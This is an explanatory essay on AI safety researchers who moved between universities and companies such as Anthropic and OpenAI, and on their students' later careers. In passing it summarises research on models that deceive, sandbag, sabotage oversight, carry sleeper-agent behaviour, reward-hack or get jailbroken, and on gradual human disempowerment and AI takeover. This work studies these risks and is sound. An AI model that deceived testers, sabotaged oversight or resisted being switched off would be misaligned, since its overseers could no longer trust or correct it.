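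Some of their choices also made the task easier than real supervision. They told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do with a system more knowledgeable than any expert. This probably taught the participants little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. They also dropped one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. This was defensible, since sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but it removed the people whom the model was least likely to help. The assistant was also meant to be useful, whereas the NYU group later set a harder test with dishonest consultants.

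The experiment depended on Anthropic mainly for its unreleased model, and this advantage was brief. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, November 2022, and by the following year the NYU researchers were using GPT-4 in their debates.

### Assessing Claude before its release

Bowman stayed on leave from NYU after his sabbatical year ended in 2023. He wrote on his NYU page that he was spending most of the longer leave leading a research group on alignment and evaluation at Anthropic. He had received tenure shortly before he founded the NYU group, so a long absence was much less risky for him than it would have been for an assistant professor. In September 2026, he still described his work as technical AI safety at Anthropic, and his leave no longer had an end date. According to an undated MATS profile, he leads a group working on alignment and on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems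 have interests that people ought to consider.

Much of the group's work concerns evaluation. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. In May 2025 the card for Claude Opus 4 included an alignment assessment, an investigation of the model's tendencies and apparent goals. Bowman said on Twitter that he thought it was by far the most thorough anyone had carried out before a launch. The team had spent many person-months on it and found no sign of systematic deception. They also found no sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, though he said sandbagging was hard to rule out with certainty. The model did not hide the worrying things it did. Testers who tried hard enough could get it to help eagerly with some obviously harmful requests.

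nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, objected that a deceptive and misaligned model might have produced the same findings. The pseudonymous writer strongly doubted that Opus 4 was such a model, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the system card. Some of Anthropic's researchers answered that the assessment was not a safety case, a complete argument that a system is safe to deploy. In their view Opus 4 was not aligned well enough to support one, and the better argument was that it lacked the abilities to do serious damage.

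Bowman then worked on something closer to a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It assessed whether the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, used information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages on nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. He said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it expected later, along with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

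The team also needed to know whether its methods would catch a bad model. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a study in which researchers trained models to sabotage the company, then tried to detect them with the usual pre-release audit. They reported that the audit could catch an overt saboteur. This is useful evidence about models that do not hide, but nostalgebraist was worried about one that does. The same month, Anthropic released a new version of Petri, its openly available auditing tool, in which one model holds test conversations with another. Outside researchers can run Petri on any model they can access, though usually not before its release.

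By then the assessments had a more formal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes the alignment assessment among the main claims in its argument that the risk of sabotage is low. Another claim is about how aligned one should expect a model to be before testing it, given what training rewards and how hard researchers have found it to deliberately produce a coherently misaligned model. This partly answers nostalgebraist, because a deceptive model cannot improve that evidence by behaving well in tests.

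### Duvenaud's sixteen months at the company

Duvenaud's work at Anthropic began with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and strengthen its safeguards accordingly. Such tests are unreliable if a model can interfere with them, so Duvenaud's team, Alignment Evaluations, had to provide evidence that this had not happened. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), the team's main paper, covered several ways a model might secretly undermine human decisions or oversight. It found that basic oversight was probably enough for the models of the time, but that more capable ones would probably need more.

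He told Filan that the work had been stressful and that the team had spent a long time arguing about what it had to prove. In *Safeguarding the future*, an article by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society in Toronto, he said most people were fairly sure that models of that generation posed no serious danger of this kind, but it was still hard to produce definitive evidence that something could not happen.

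The work also showed him that Anthropic's policy covered sudden catastrophes but not the slower changes he expected from AI, such as job losses, more surveillance and different social habits. Companies had made few commitments about gradual, legal changes, and he was not sure what a company could do about them. But he thought people did not appreciate "how narrow the formal safety efforts of these companies are" compared with the changes the companies themselves expected.

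### Why he went back

Duvenaud's time at Anthropic was an extended sabbatical, a phrase also used in the show notes of a 2025 podcast by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His return to Toronto was therefore expected. In interviews he mostly explained what he wanted to do there, and only indirectly why he left Anthropic.

His main reason was that Anthropic needed him less than it had. He told Filan that its alignment science group had been much smaller and more experimental when he arrived. He mentioned a recent essay by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, who no longer considered technical alignment particularly neglected. Duvenaud did not go quite that far, and still thought the field was badly neglected in the grand scheme of things.

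Later events fit this account, since this line of work continued without Duvenaud. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped with the sabotage evaluations, co-authored Bowman's risk report a year after Duvenaud left.

In a January 2026 interview with the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that tenure was doing exactly what it was supposed to do by letting someone pursue "some crazy direction that most people disagree with", even one in which he might have no particular expertise. He had plenty of complaints about academia, but not about this, which he said his university encouraged.

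Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he was still very worried about AI systems escaping human control, and that research to prevent it was "massively underinvested in". He thought the slower problem he now worked on received even less attention relative to its importance, but admitted that it was much harder to make progress on.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Duvenaud wrote with Jan Kulveit and four others, appeared three months after he left Anthropic. They argued that people could lose control of their future even if alignment worked and AI systems did what their operators wanted. Duvenaud's explanation to 80,000 Hours was that institutions have served people partly because they needed people, and that AI would remove that need.

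Duvenaud started with jobs. Economists often reply to predictions of mass unemployment that there is no fixed number of jobs, and that people who are worse than machines at everything could still trade profitably by doing what they are least bad at. He accepted this in principle, but argued that employers also have to supervise people and correct their mistakes, which could eventually cost more than the work was worth. Few employers would want to hire a twelve-year-old for a dollar an hour, even if it were legal. He expected that letting a human surgeon perform an important operation would one day seem just as irresponsible, and that competition would force even employers who liked working with people to replace them.

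Governments would then have less reason to treat their citizens well. Duvenaud argued that Western states have done so for two or three centuries because personal freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. A state that got its wealth and its army from machines would not need personal freedom or private property. Citizens who lived on government payments would have every reason to campaign for larger ones, which would make politics less stable. Countries that kept their citizens out of power might therefore do better than countries that shared power with them.

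Kulveit developed the part about culture. In the past, groups with sufficiently harmful customs tended to die out or adopt better ones, so most customs were compatible with survival. Wealth and a shared global culture have already weakened this pressure. AI systems that write for one another and talk to people for much of the day could spread ideas that do people no good, even if nobody intended it.

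Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, asked why people would not each have a loyal AI that saw these dangers coming and told them how to vote or what to avoid. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but he had two doubts. People may all foresee a disaster and still fail to prevent it, as he thought had happened with the First World War and happens when companies grow more bureaucratic. Governments might also not let citizens have fully loyal AI systems, because these could organise effective protests against the government. Governments would have a good excuse for this, since nobody wants AI to help terrorists.

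Both doubts are reasonable, but neither shows that good advice would fail. His examples come from a world without such advisers, and he conceded that AI would also make it easier to see what was happening and to cooperate. He said one of the central claims was that it was unclear which effect would be stronger in the long run, which is considerably weaker than predicting that people will lose control.

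Some people he had consulted suggested that a vastly richer civilisation could spend a tiny share of its wealth on keeping the Earth as a nature reserve for humans. He told Filan that this was plausible but might come too late. In the same way, a city may build over the forest beside it before it is rich and organised enough to create a green belt.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of "doom" at 70% to 80%, meaning that by 2100 something would have destroyed almost everything he values. He included both sudden AI takeovers and gradual decline, and thought the most likely future was some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a faster seizure of power. If he counted a future of thriving non-human successors as good, he would put the chance at only 5% or 10%. Much of the disagreement about the paper may therefore be about what counts as a bad outcome. Wiblin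 mentioned that some of its critics expected the scenario to happen and did not necessarily mind.

The thesis is also hard to test. Some of Duvenaud's colleagues are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions that forecasters could answer, but most of the obvious measures are ambiguous. Duvenaud said that a sharp fall in sexually transmitted diseases, for example, could mean that people had stopped meeting one another or that public health had improved. The share of the economy that goes to humans would also be inconclusive, because people might by then disagree about who counts as human.

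### What he has done since

Duvenaud now works mainly on civilizational alignment (MATS, *David Duvenaud*), or how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once AI can do most human work. His first workshop on the subject, Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, took place on 14 July 2025 with support from the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He wanted to ground speculation in evidence, according to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. He helped organise two more workshops, in December 2025 and May 2026, and wrote or co-wrote opinion pieces for the *Guardian* and *The Economist*.

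Duvenaud has co-chaired the Schwartz Reisman Institute since 2024, according to his CV, though LawZero's profile, *David Duvenaud*, lists him as a co-director. Since June 2025 he has been a scientific adviser to LawZero, a non-profit that the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. He also advises Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and in 2025 he sat on a Canadian government advisory group on safe and secure AI.

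In a project closer to his old technical work, he and Alec Radford, known for his work on OpenAI's first GPT models, have been training language models only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers can ask such a model to predict events after that date and check how often it is right. If the method works, a similar model trained on text up to the present could estimate the effects of a particular policy, and Duvenaud hoped that governments might trust it as a neutral party in negotiations.

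The hard part is keeping later knowledge out of the old text. One misdated document can reveal later events, and so can a question, since asking about a war between two unlikely countries suggests that something happened. In 2026, Duvenaud, Radford and a colleague released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model "from 1930". Duvenaud worried that he enjoyed technical puzzles like these too much and would neglect the problems that mattered.

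Duvenaud also advised a start-up, Workshop Labs, from June 2025 to March 2026. It planned to give people AI assistants, trained on their own data, that could do their work and earn wages for them. He told 80,000 Hours he had warned its founders that the company would be good and bad in the same ways as Anthropic, because it could point to more reckless competitors but would be doing almost the same thing and creating many of the same dangers. Thinking Machines, another AI company, later bought Workshop Labs.

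### Access, publication and what each man gave up

Bowman could not have done his later work outside a company, because no outsider could have spent months examining Claude Opus 4 before its release or questioned hundreds of employees about how Anthropic used its models. Duvenaud also needed inside access, including to versions of Claude without the usual restrictions. But the public could already use the models he tested, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and his team published its methods so that others could adapt them. His research on gradual disempowerment needs no such access. He thinks companies could help it most by publishing more data on how people use their models, as Anthropic does in its Economic Index.

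Bowman and Duvenaud both seem to have published research at Anthropic without much trouble. Bowman's forum posts from 2023 and 2024 cover subjects such as whether models' written reasoning is honest and how to detect "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour. Duvenaud's CV includes a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting round the safeguards of models like Anthropic's. For the assessments of unreleased models, however, readers have to rely on the company's account of its own product, except for the parts that an outside group such as METR has reviewed.

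Duvenaud has been freer to comment since he left Anthropic. In his last week there, Filan asked him how worried ordinary users of Claude should be. He began to answer, then stopped and said he did not want to speak for the company. Within a few months he was publicly criticising companies' safety commitments as too narrow.

Bowman gave up the lab he had just founded but kept his title and, as far as is publicly known, the right to return. Duvenaud lost less, since he returned to the same chair. He did lose his advisory roles at Cohere and Radical Ventures, which ended the month he joined Anthropic, while his CV lists no invited talks between January 2023 and July 2024.

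When Duvenaud went back, he lost some control over the sabotage evaluations. His team had published them by a fixed date, with a list of their faults, and he told Filan that improving them was now out of his hands. He also has far less computing power. The talkie model has a quarter as many parameters as the one Bowman used in 2022, and Duvenaud said in early 2026 that the forecasting project was still using "pretty small models".

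Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that most of the machine learning researchers who shared his view that human-level AI might arrive soon had gone to companies. One was his Toronto colleague Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI. He found the colleagues who remained at the university largely dismissive.

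## Other professors who moved, and funded professors who stayed

At least four other computer science professors have gone to frontier companies to work on AI safety. Like the three from New York and Toronto, they kept their university posts, but only one of them, Anca Dragan, clearly had a lab that already worked on alignment.

| | University post | Work at the company | Terms | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
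| Anca Dragan | Associate professor, University of California, Berkeley | Heads AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, since early 2024 or before | Leave | Holds both posts (July 2026) |
| Aleksander Madry | Professor of computing, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | At OpenAI from 2023 to May 2026; led its Preparedness team until mid-2024 | Leave | On leave from MIT, returning to OpenAI (October 2026) |
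| Boaz Barak | Professor of computer science, Harvard | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | Part time at both | Teaching at Harvard (October 2026) |
| Scott Aaronson | Professor of computer science, University of Texas at Austin | Guest researcher at OpenAI for two years, until 2024 or later | Leave, now over | In his Texas chair |

None of these seven professors appears to have resigned their chair. But professors who resign are easier to miss, because they lose their university pages and later reports describe them only as company staff, so the true share who kept their posts may be lower.

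### Dragan and the off switch

Dragan's lab at Berkeley, InterACT, studied how robots, from assistive robots to autonomous cars, should behave around people. According to Edge's *Anca Dragan*, a biography from her time as an assistant professor, she was also a co-PI of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre on which Bowman wanted to model his own. Her main interest within alignment was preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, allowing for their mistakes and biases.

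*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which she wrote with Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and their doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is a simple example of the centre's approach. A robot is considering an action but does not know whether its owner wants it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the owner. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the average rises to 5. Because the robot is unsure what the owner wants, it does best by leaving the off switch working. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain, and shrinks if the owner often makes the wrong choice.

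Dragan's reasons for working on safety differed from Bowman's. In her statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon. She worried instead that designers had no good way to prevent harmful side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even if the tools were capable but narrow. Her case for alignment did not depend on a forecast about human-level AI, and her lab did not need to change direction when language models improved.

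She nevertheless joined a company that is trying to build general AI. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article about scientists leaving universities, reports that she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. She describes herself as on leave from Berkeley in her biography on Underline's *Anca Dragan*, and FAR AI's *Anca Dragan* still listed her posts at both Berkeley and the company in July 2026.

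The bibliography *Anca D. Dragan* lists two papers from October 2025 that continue the themes of her Berkeley lab, one on letting people control recommender systems in ordinary language and one on training AI agents to empower humans. It also lists *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, which is much closer to her company job. Joint papers are weak evidence that she still runs the lab, since students often keep publishing with an absent adviser until they graduate. Her title also does not show whether she is admitting new students.

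### Madry's leave from MIT, and from OpenAI

In March 2023, Madry directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-led the MIT AI Policy Forum, according to the biography he gave for a congressional hearing (U.S. Congress, 2023). MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way* described his aim as making models more reliable, understandable and robust.

His lab was best known for its work on adversarial examples, such as images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed training a network to minimise the average, over its training images, of

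max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The maximum is over all changes δ below a chosen size. For each image, the algorithm first looks for the small change that does the most damage, then adjusts the network to get the changed image right. This is not alignment research in Bowman's sense, because the goal is already clear and the network only has to meet it under attack. But it trains people to ask about a system's worst behaviour instead of its average, which is also what a safety evaluator has to do.

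Madry joined OpenAI later in 2023. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he led Preparedness, a team the company created that year to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act more autonomously. He led it for about a year at most. In July 2024, OpenAI gave the team to two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, and put Madry on a research project that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as very important, Kaur and Biswas reported in *OpenAI confie un nouveau projet à Madry*. The new job was about AI reasoning.

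A spokesman said Madry would have a larger role in the research organisation, and Madry may have welcomed the change. But he spent most of his nearly three years at OpenAI in a job that was not mainly about safety. A tenured professor can work on a problem for as long as he likes, as Duvenaud pointed out, but a company can move an employee whenever its priorities change.

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy, but he stayed on leave from MIT. On 19 October he announced that he was returning to OpenAI, and wrote that what he had thought was leaving "became more of a sabbatical" (post reproduced in La Nación's *Prioridad central*, 2026). His use of "sabbatical" for five months away from a company suggests that he now regards OpenAI, not MIT, as his regular workplace.

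Madry said he was returning because the pace of AI progress had changed, and that safety had to become a central priority. He will work with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked him to come back to study how the pace and implications of progress should affect the company's strategy. In September, OpenAI had rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capabilities under the framework that Madry's old team used, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. Infobae noted that neither man had given Madry's formal title.

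Madry has been less present at MIT. His university page lists no course after an algorithms class in spring 2023. The page also invites people who want to work with him to apply to the doctoral programme and mention his name, but the invitation may be out of date. In August 2026 the page still said he was spending his leave at OpenAI, three months after he had left the company.

### Barak's two part-time jobs

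Barak came to alignment from theoretical computer science. The courses he lists up to 2023 are mostly on cryptography, the theory of computation and the foundations of deep learning. He is now Harvard's Catalyst Professor of Computer Science and, according to his short biography, a member of OpenAI's technical staff working on alignment and safety. He holds both posts part time, as he explained in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*.

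Grosse has a similar arrangement but has said less about its terms. Barak's also lets him do ordinary departmental work. Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak* lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies in the spring, which a professor on full leave could hardly be.

In autumn 2025 Barak taught CS 2881R, which his head teaching fellow, Roy Rinberg, called Harvard's first AI safety course. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) describes a graduate course with four teaching fellows that met for nearly three hours every Thursday and required proofs, probability, information theory and basic machine learning. The lectures covered technical subjects, such as alignment training and attacks that get round a model's safeguards, as well as AI's economic effects and government policy. Barak compared the course to a "tasting menu". He accepted that it could not cover any one subject in depth, and was not sure he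 wanted to change that.

In the evaluation published by Harvard (2025), 35 of the course's 65 students gave it an overall rating. The average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department mean of 3.99, and about two-thirds of those who answered chose the top mark. The students who didn't answer may have liked the course less, so the comparison with other courses is only approximate.

Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) also collects students' research projects. One group of four studied subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up the other model's hidden traits. For example, a model with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. This matters for alignment because developers often train one model on text from another, and may not be able to find an unwanted trait by reading the text.

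In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Rinberg published the course's materials, described how he and his colleagues ran it, and encouraged other universities to start their own. Barak taught it again in autumn 2026. The lectures listed on his blog, Windows on Theory (2026), include one by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on cyber capabilities and one by Barak on how developers train and run language models. In October, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones lectured on the economics of AI, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, lectured on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Some of the students who wrote up the lectures for Barak (2026) were undergraduates, including one in her second year who was already doing research on jailbreaks.

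Barak acknowledged the drawback that a member of OpenAI's alignment team is deciding what Harvard students learn about AI safety, including the safety policies of companies like his own. He tries to invite a range of speakers, which reduces the problem, but he still chooses them.

Bowman set up an alignment group at NYU and then joined a company. The order was almost the reverse at Harvard. Judging by his list of courses, Barak had taught little or nothing on alignment before his OpenAI job, and he taught a course on it at Harvard afterwards. The job took some of his time away from the university, but he might not have taught the course without it.

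### Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

Aaronson, known for his work on quantum computing and computational complexity, had no alignment lab to leave either. When Filan interviewed him for AXRP in April 2023, he was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He was still on leave there in 2024, according to SXSW's *Scott Aaronson*, and he spent two years there in total, according to World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*. Like Bowman, he stayed longer than planned, but he then returned to his university.

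Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was following one of his students into the field. He had taught Paul Christiano as an undergraduate at MIT, where Christiano's course project grew into a paper they wrote together on quantum money. Christiano earned a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part time on AI safety, and later helped start OpenAI's safety group. He and two other researchers proposed the debate method that Bowman's group tested. As a student, he had also written a prize-winning paper on network algorithms with Madry.

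Christiano learned from both professors years before either took up AI safety. Measuring a university's contribution to AI safety only by its alignment labs would leave out people like him, who studied other subjects there.

### The wider hiring of 2026, and Tsimerman's change of plan

By 2026, companies were hiring professors from many more fields. *The Atlantic* counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026). Anthropic's recent recruits included an economist, a theoretical physicist and a philosopher. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) described three economics professors whom Google and Anthropic had hired since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Such reports seldom show that a professor went to work on alignment, so those who did are probably a small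 minority.

张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join AI labs on sabbatical to stay there. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and return to research with graduate students who have little equipment. Of the seven professors who went to work on safety, five took full leave, and two of them, Duvenaud and Aaronson, have returned. Five people are too few to test his prediction, and the other three, Madry, Dragan and Bowman, may still come back.

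Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, announced in July 2026, minutes after receiving the Fields Medal, that he would soon start work in OpenAI's safety division. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he had told the *Toronto Star* that a machine learning lab was the best place for him to work on safety, and he was leaving the university. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) reported that he was only taking leave. He had already moved away from number theory and, because he was unsure what future mathematics had, stopped supervising graduate students who did not work with AI.

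He did not take the job. In September he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, whose essay on neglected problems Duvenaud had cited when explaining why he left Anthropic. Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman, that the non-profit would hire dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and begin its first research semester in January. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million, about 60% of what it had spent on its entire 2022 round. The institute plans to work with OpenAI and other labs.

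Tsimerman's decision shows that a professor who finds a university too slow or too narrow for alignment work does not have to join a company. But few people are likely to raise $10 million within weeks of changing their plans, and an institute outside the companies will have the same trouble as a university getting access to unreleased models.

### Grantees who moved and grantees who stayed

Open Philanthropy's 2022 round allows a rough comparison between professors who moved and professors who did not. Good Ventures' published list has 24 names, all at universities or similar academic institutes except Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI. Only two of the seven professors who joined companies, Bowman and Grosse, are on it, so the other five moves are not evidence of what became of this money.

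Chelsea Finn, one of the other 22 recipients, kept her post at Stanford but co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2024. David Bau of Northeastern University and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT are better examples of professors who continued to run alignment-related university labs.

#### Bau's work on the inside of models

Bau's grant, like Grosse's, was for interpretability. Bau had already worked with Madry's lab on *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), which changed how an image classifier handles a particular feature without a large new data set. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which he wrote with three colleagues, similarly edited facts in a language model.

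They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it would normally complete with "Seattle". They then scrambled its representation of the words "Space Needle" so that it could no longer answer, and restored its original internal states one at a time. The states that brought back the answer were mostly in the middle layers, at the last word of the name. The researchers could make the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome by changing a single weight matrix in one of those layers, and the change often carried over to related questions.

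Other researchers later found that this tracing method poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. The experiment showed that one can change a fact in a model, but it was less convincing about where the model stores that fact. The paper first appeared in February 2022, two months before Good Ventures dates the grants, so Open Philanthropy was supporting research that had already begun.

Bau also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for which the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million. Researchers use it to run experiments on the internals of openly released models too large for their own computers. It gives many universities some of the access that Grosse had relied on Anthropic for, and they can keep using it after a paper is finished. Researchers cannot use it to study Claude or GPT this way because the developers do not release the models'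 parameters.

After its 2022 support, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern another $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. That is nearly $550,000 a year, enough to pay about six postdocs the minimum salary Bowman offered in 2023, before overheads and computing.

#### Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell, the former Berkeley student who worked on the off-switch game, received his grant for work on truthful and honest AI. In July 2026, he described himself as an associate professor who runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The group's research includes interpreting the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee AI. It also lists policy, recommendation, and the incentives of people and machines among its subjects.

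One of its most useful papers is a survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which Hadfield-Menell's doctoral student Stephen Casper wrote with him and about thirty others, many from other universities. It sorts the problems with this common training method into those that better engineering might solve and those that would remain. One that would remain is that people cannot reliably judge answers to questions that are too hard for them, a problem Bowman's group was studying with debate. Another is that one set of rewards cannot represent people who disagree, which is close to the objection Potts had raised with Bowman.

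Hadfield-Menell still recruits doctoral students, and gets so many enquiries that he asks applicants to fill in a form instead of emailing him. He and Madry belong to the same MIT department and laboratory. An applicant in 2026 could name either as a possible supervisor, but Madry was on leave.

#### How far the comparison goes

Bau and Hadfield-Menell kept alignment-related labs going for years without joining a company, but this does not show that Bowman and Grosse would have done as well by staying. The professors chose whether to move and the companies chose whom to invite, so the two groups probably differed from the start. For example, Grosse had worked for years on the curvature approximations that Anthropic's influence study needed, while Bau's methods worked well on models that anyone could download.

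The two who stayed are also among the more successful recipients. A fair comparison would include professors whose projects ended when the money ran out, and grantees with less famous groups. Later grants are a flawed measure, because a professor on long leave has less reason to apply for them. Counting papers would miss much of Bowman's work at Anthropic, where he spent months on a single risk report.

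He He is the closest match for Bowman, since she had a grant from the same round and stayed at NYU. But she also helps lead the group he founded, so the two cases are not independent. If the NYU group has done better than expected with its founder away, she deserves some of the credit.

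## Where the students and postdocs went

Students and postdocs regularly leave university labs, whether or not their professor does. Five of He He's doctoral students and postdocs at NYU finished in 2024, while she remained on the faculty. A lab can lose people without being in decline if it takes on new ones.

### Thirteen careers

The table below covers thirteen people who worked under Bowman or in the NYU Alignment Research Group, or whom Grosse or Duvenaud supervised in Toronto. All appear to have finished in 2021 or later or to be still studying, except Nikita Nangia, whose finishing year is uncertain. The table is incomplete, since the NYU group alone started with about a dozen researchers.

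| Person | Role | Supervisor | Finished | First job | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi Feng | Postdoc, NYU | Bowman and He He | 2024 | Assistant professor, George Washington University | Same |
| Julian Michael | Research scientist, NYU | Bowman's group | Not confirmed | Scale AI, unconfirmed | Meta, unconfirmed |
| Jacob Pfau | Doctoral student, NYU | Bowman and He He | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Doctoral student |
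| David Rein, Salsabila Mahdi, Miles Turpin, Asa Cooper Stickland | Researchers, NYU | Bowman's group | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Nikita Nangia | Doctoral student, NYU | Bowman | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Cem Anil | Doctoral student, Toronto | Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton | By July 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Juhan Bae | Doctoral student, Toronto | Grosse | Not confirmed | Not confirmed; worked at Anthropic as a student | Not confirmed |
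| Jenny Bao | Doctoral student, Toronto | Grosse | Still studying in September 2025 | None yet | Doctoral student |
| Jesse Bettencourt | Doctoral student, Toronto | Duvenaud | Still studying in late 2026 | None yet; NVIDIA intern, 2025–2026 | Looking for a research job |
| Will Grathwohl | Doctoral student, Toronto | Duvenaud | 2021 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

#### From NYU

Feng is the only member of the NYU group whose job after leaving is confirmed. Feng's postdoc ended in 2024, the same year Bowman stopped leading the group, and Feng then became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

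The NYU Center for Data Science profile *Julian Michael* describes Michael as a research scientist who worked on both alignment and the formal study of meaning. He said there that he was especially interested in debate as a way of training and evaluating models. He reportedly went on to the safety lab of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, and later to Meta, but neither move is certain enough to count here.

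Before NYU, Pfau took a mathematics degree at Amherst College, a master's in philosophy at Edinburgh and a year of a machine learning master's at the École Polytechnique in France, according to a profile by the NYU Center for Data Science. Between degrees he studied how reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, can learn the wrong lesson from their training. At NYU he researched a related topic, honesty in language models. The profile describes his work as of 2022, so he may have finished at NYU since.

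Rein, Mahdi and Turpin led or helped lead some of the group's main studies, and Rein was working at Cohere during the debate experiments. Their later jobs, and Stickland's, are not confirmed. Nangia worked in research and development for a few years before NYU, where Bowman advised her doctorate. The NYU Center for Data Science now lists her among its alumni in *Nikita Nangia*, without a graduation year or job.

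The table omits Ethan Perez, who led the 2022 one-turn debate experiment with Alicia Parrish, because it is unclear whether Bowman supervised him. Perez very probably went to Anthropic. Anil's publication list on his University of Toronto page includes four Anthropic papers that Perez co-wrote. Bowman and Grosse also co-wrote all four, and Duvenaud co-wrote three. By 2024 Anthropic employed enough people from the NYU and Toronto labs for a single paper to have authors from both, along with all three professors.

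#### From Toronto

Anil is the clearest example of a student who followed a supervisor from a university into a company. He studied engineering science at Toronto and graduated first in his class in 2019. By then he had co-written three papers with Grosse, including one on changing the instrument in a musical recording. He stayed for a doctorate with Grosse and Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and worked on prover-verifier games, which Grosse had made central to his plans for safety research. He also helped with Minerva, a Google model for solving quantitative problems.

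At Anthropic, Anil first worked on the influence-function study with Grosse and Bae. He was then first author of the paper on many-shot jailbreaking and one of four equal lead contributors to Duvenaud's sabotage evaluations. According to his web page, he is on the company's alignment science team and is particularly interested in forecasting when models will develop dangerous capabilities. The newest paper on the page is from October 2024, so he could have changed jobs since then.

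Bae also worked on the influence-function study at Anthropic while he was still a student. That makes it plausible that he joined the company, but does not confirm it.

Like Anil, Bao earned an engineering science degree at Toronto and published with Grosse before starting a doctorate under him. *Xuchan (Jenny) Bao* lists her interests in training dynamics, AI safety and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system stable. Her recent papers continue both the group's older research and its newer interest in safety. They include one with Grosse on the theory of training and one on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other areas too.

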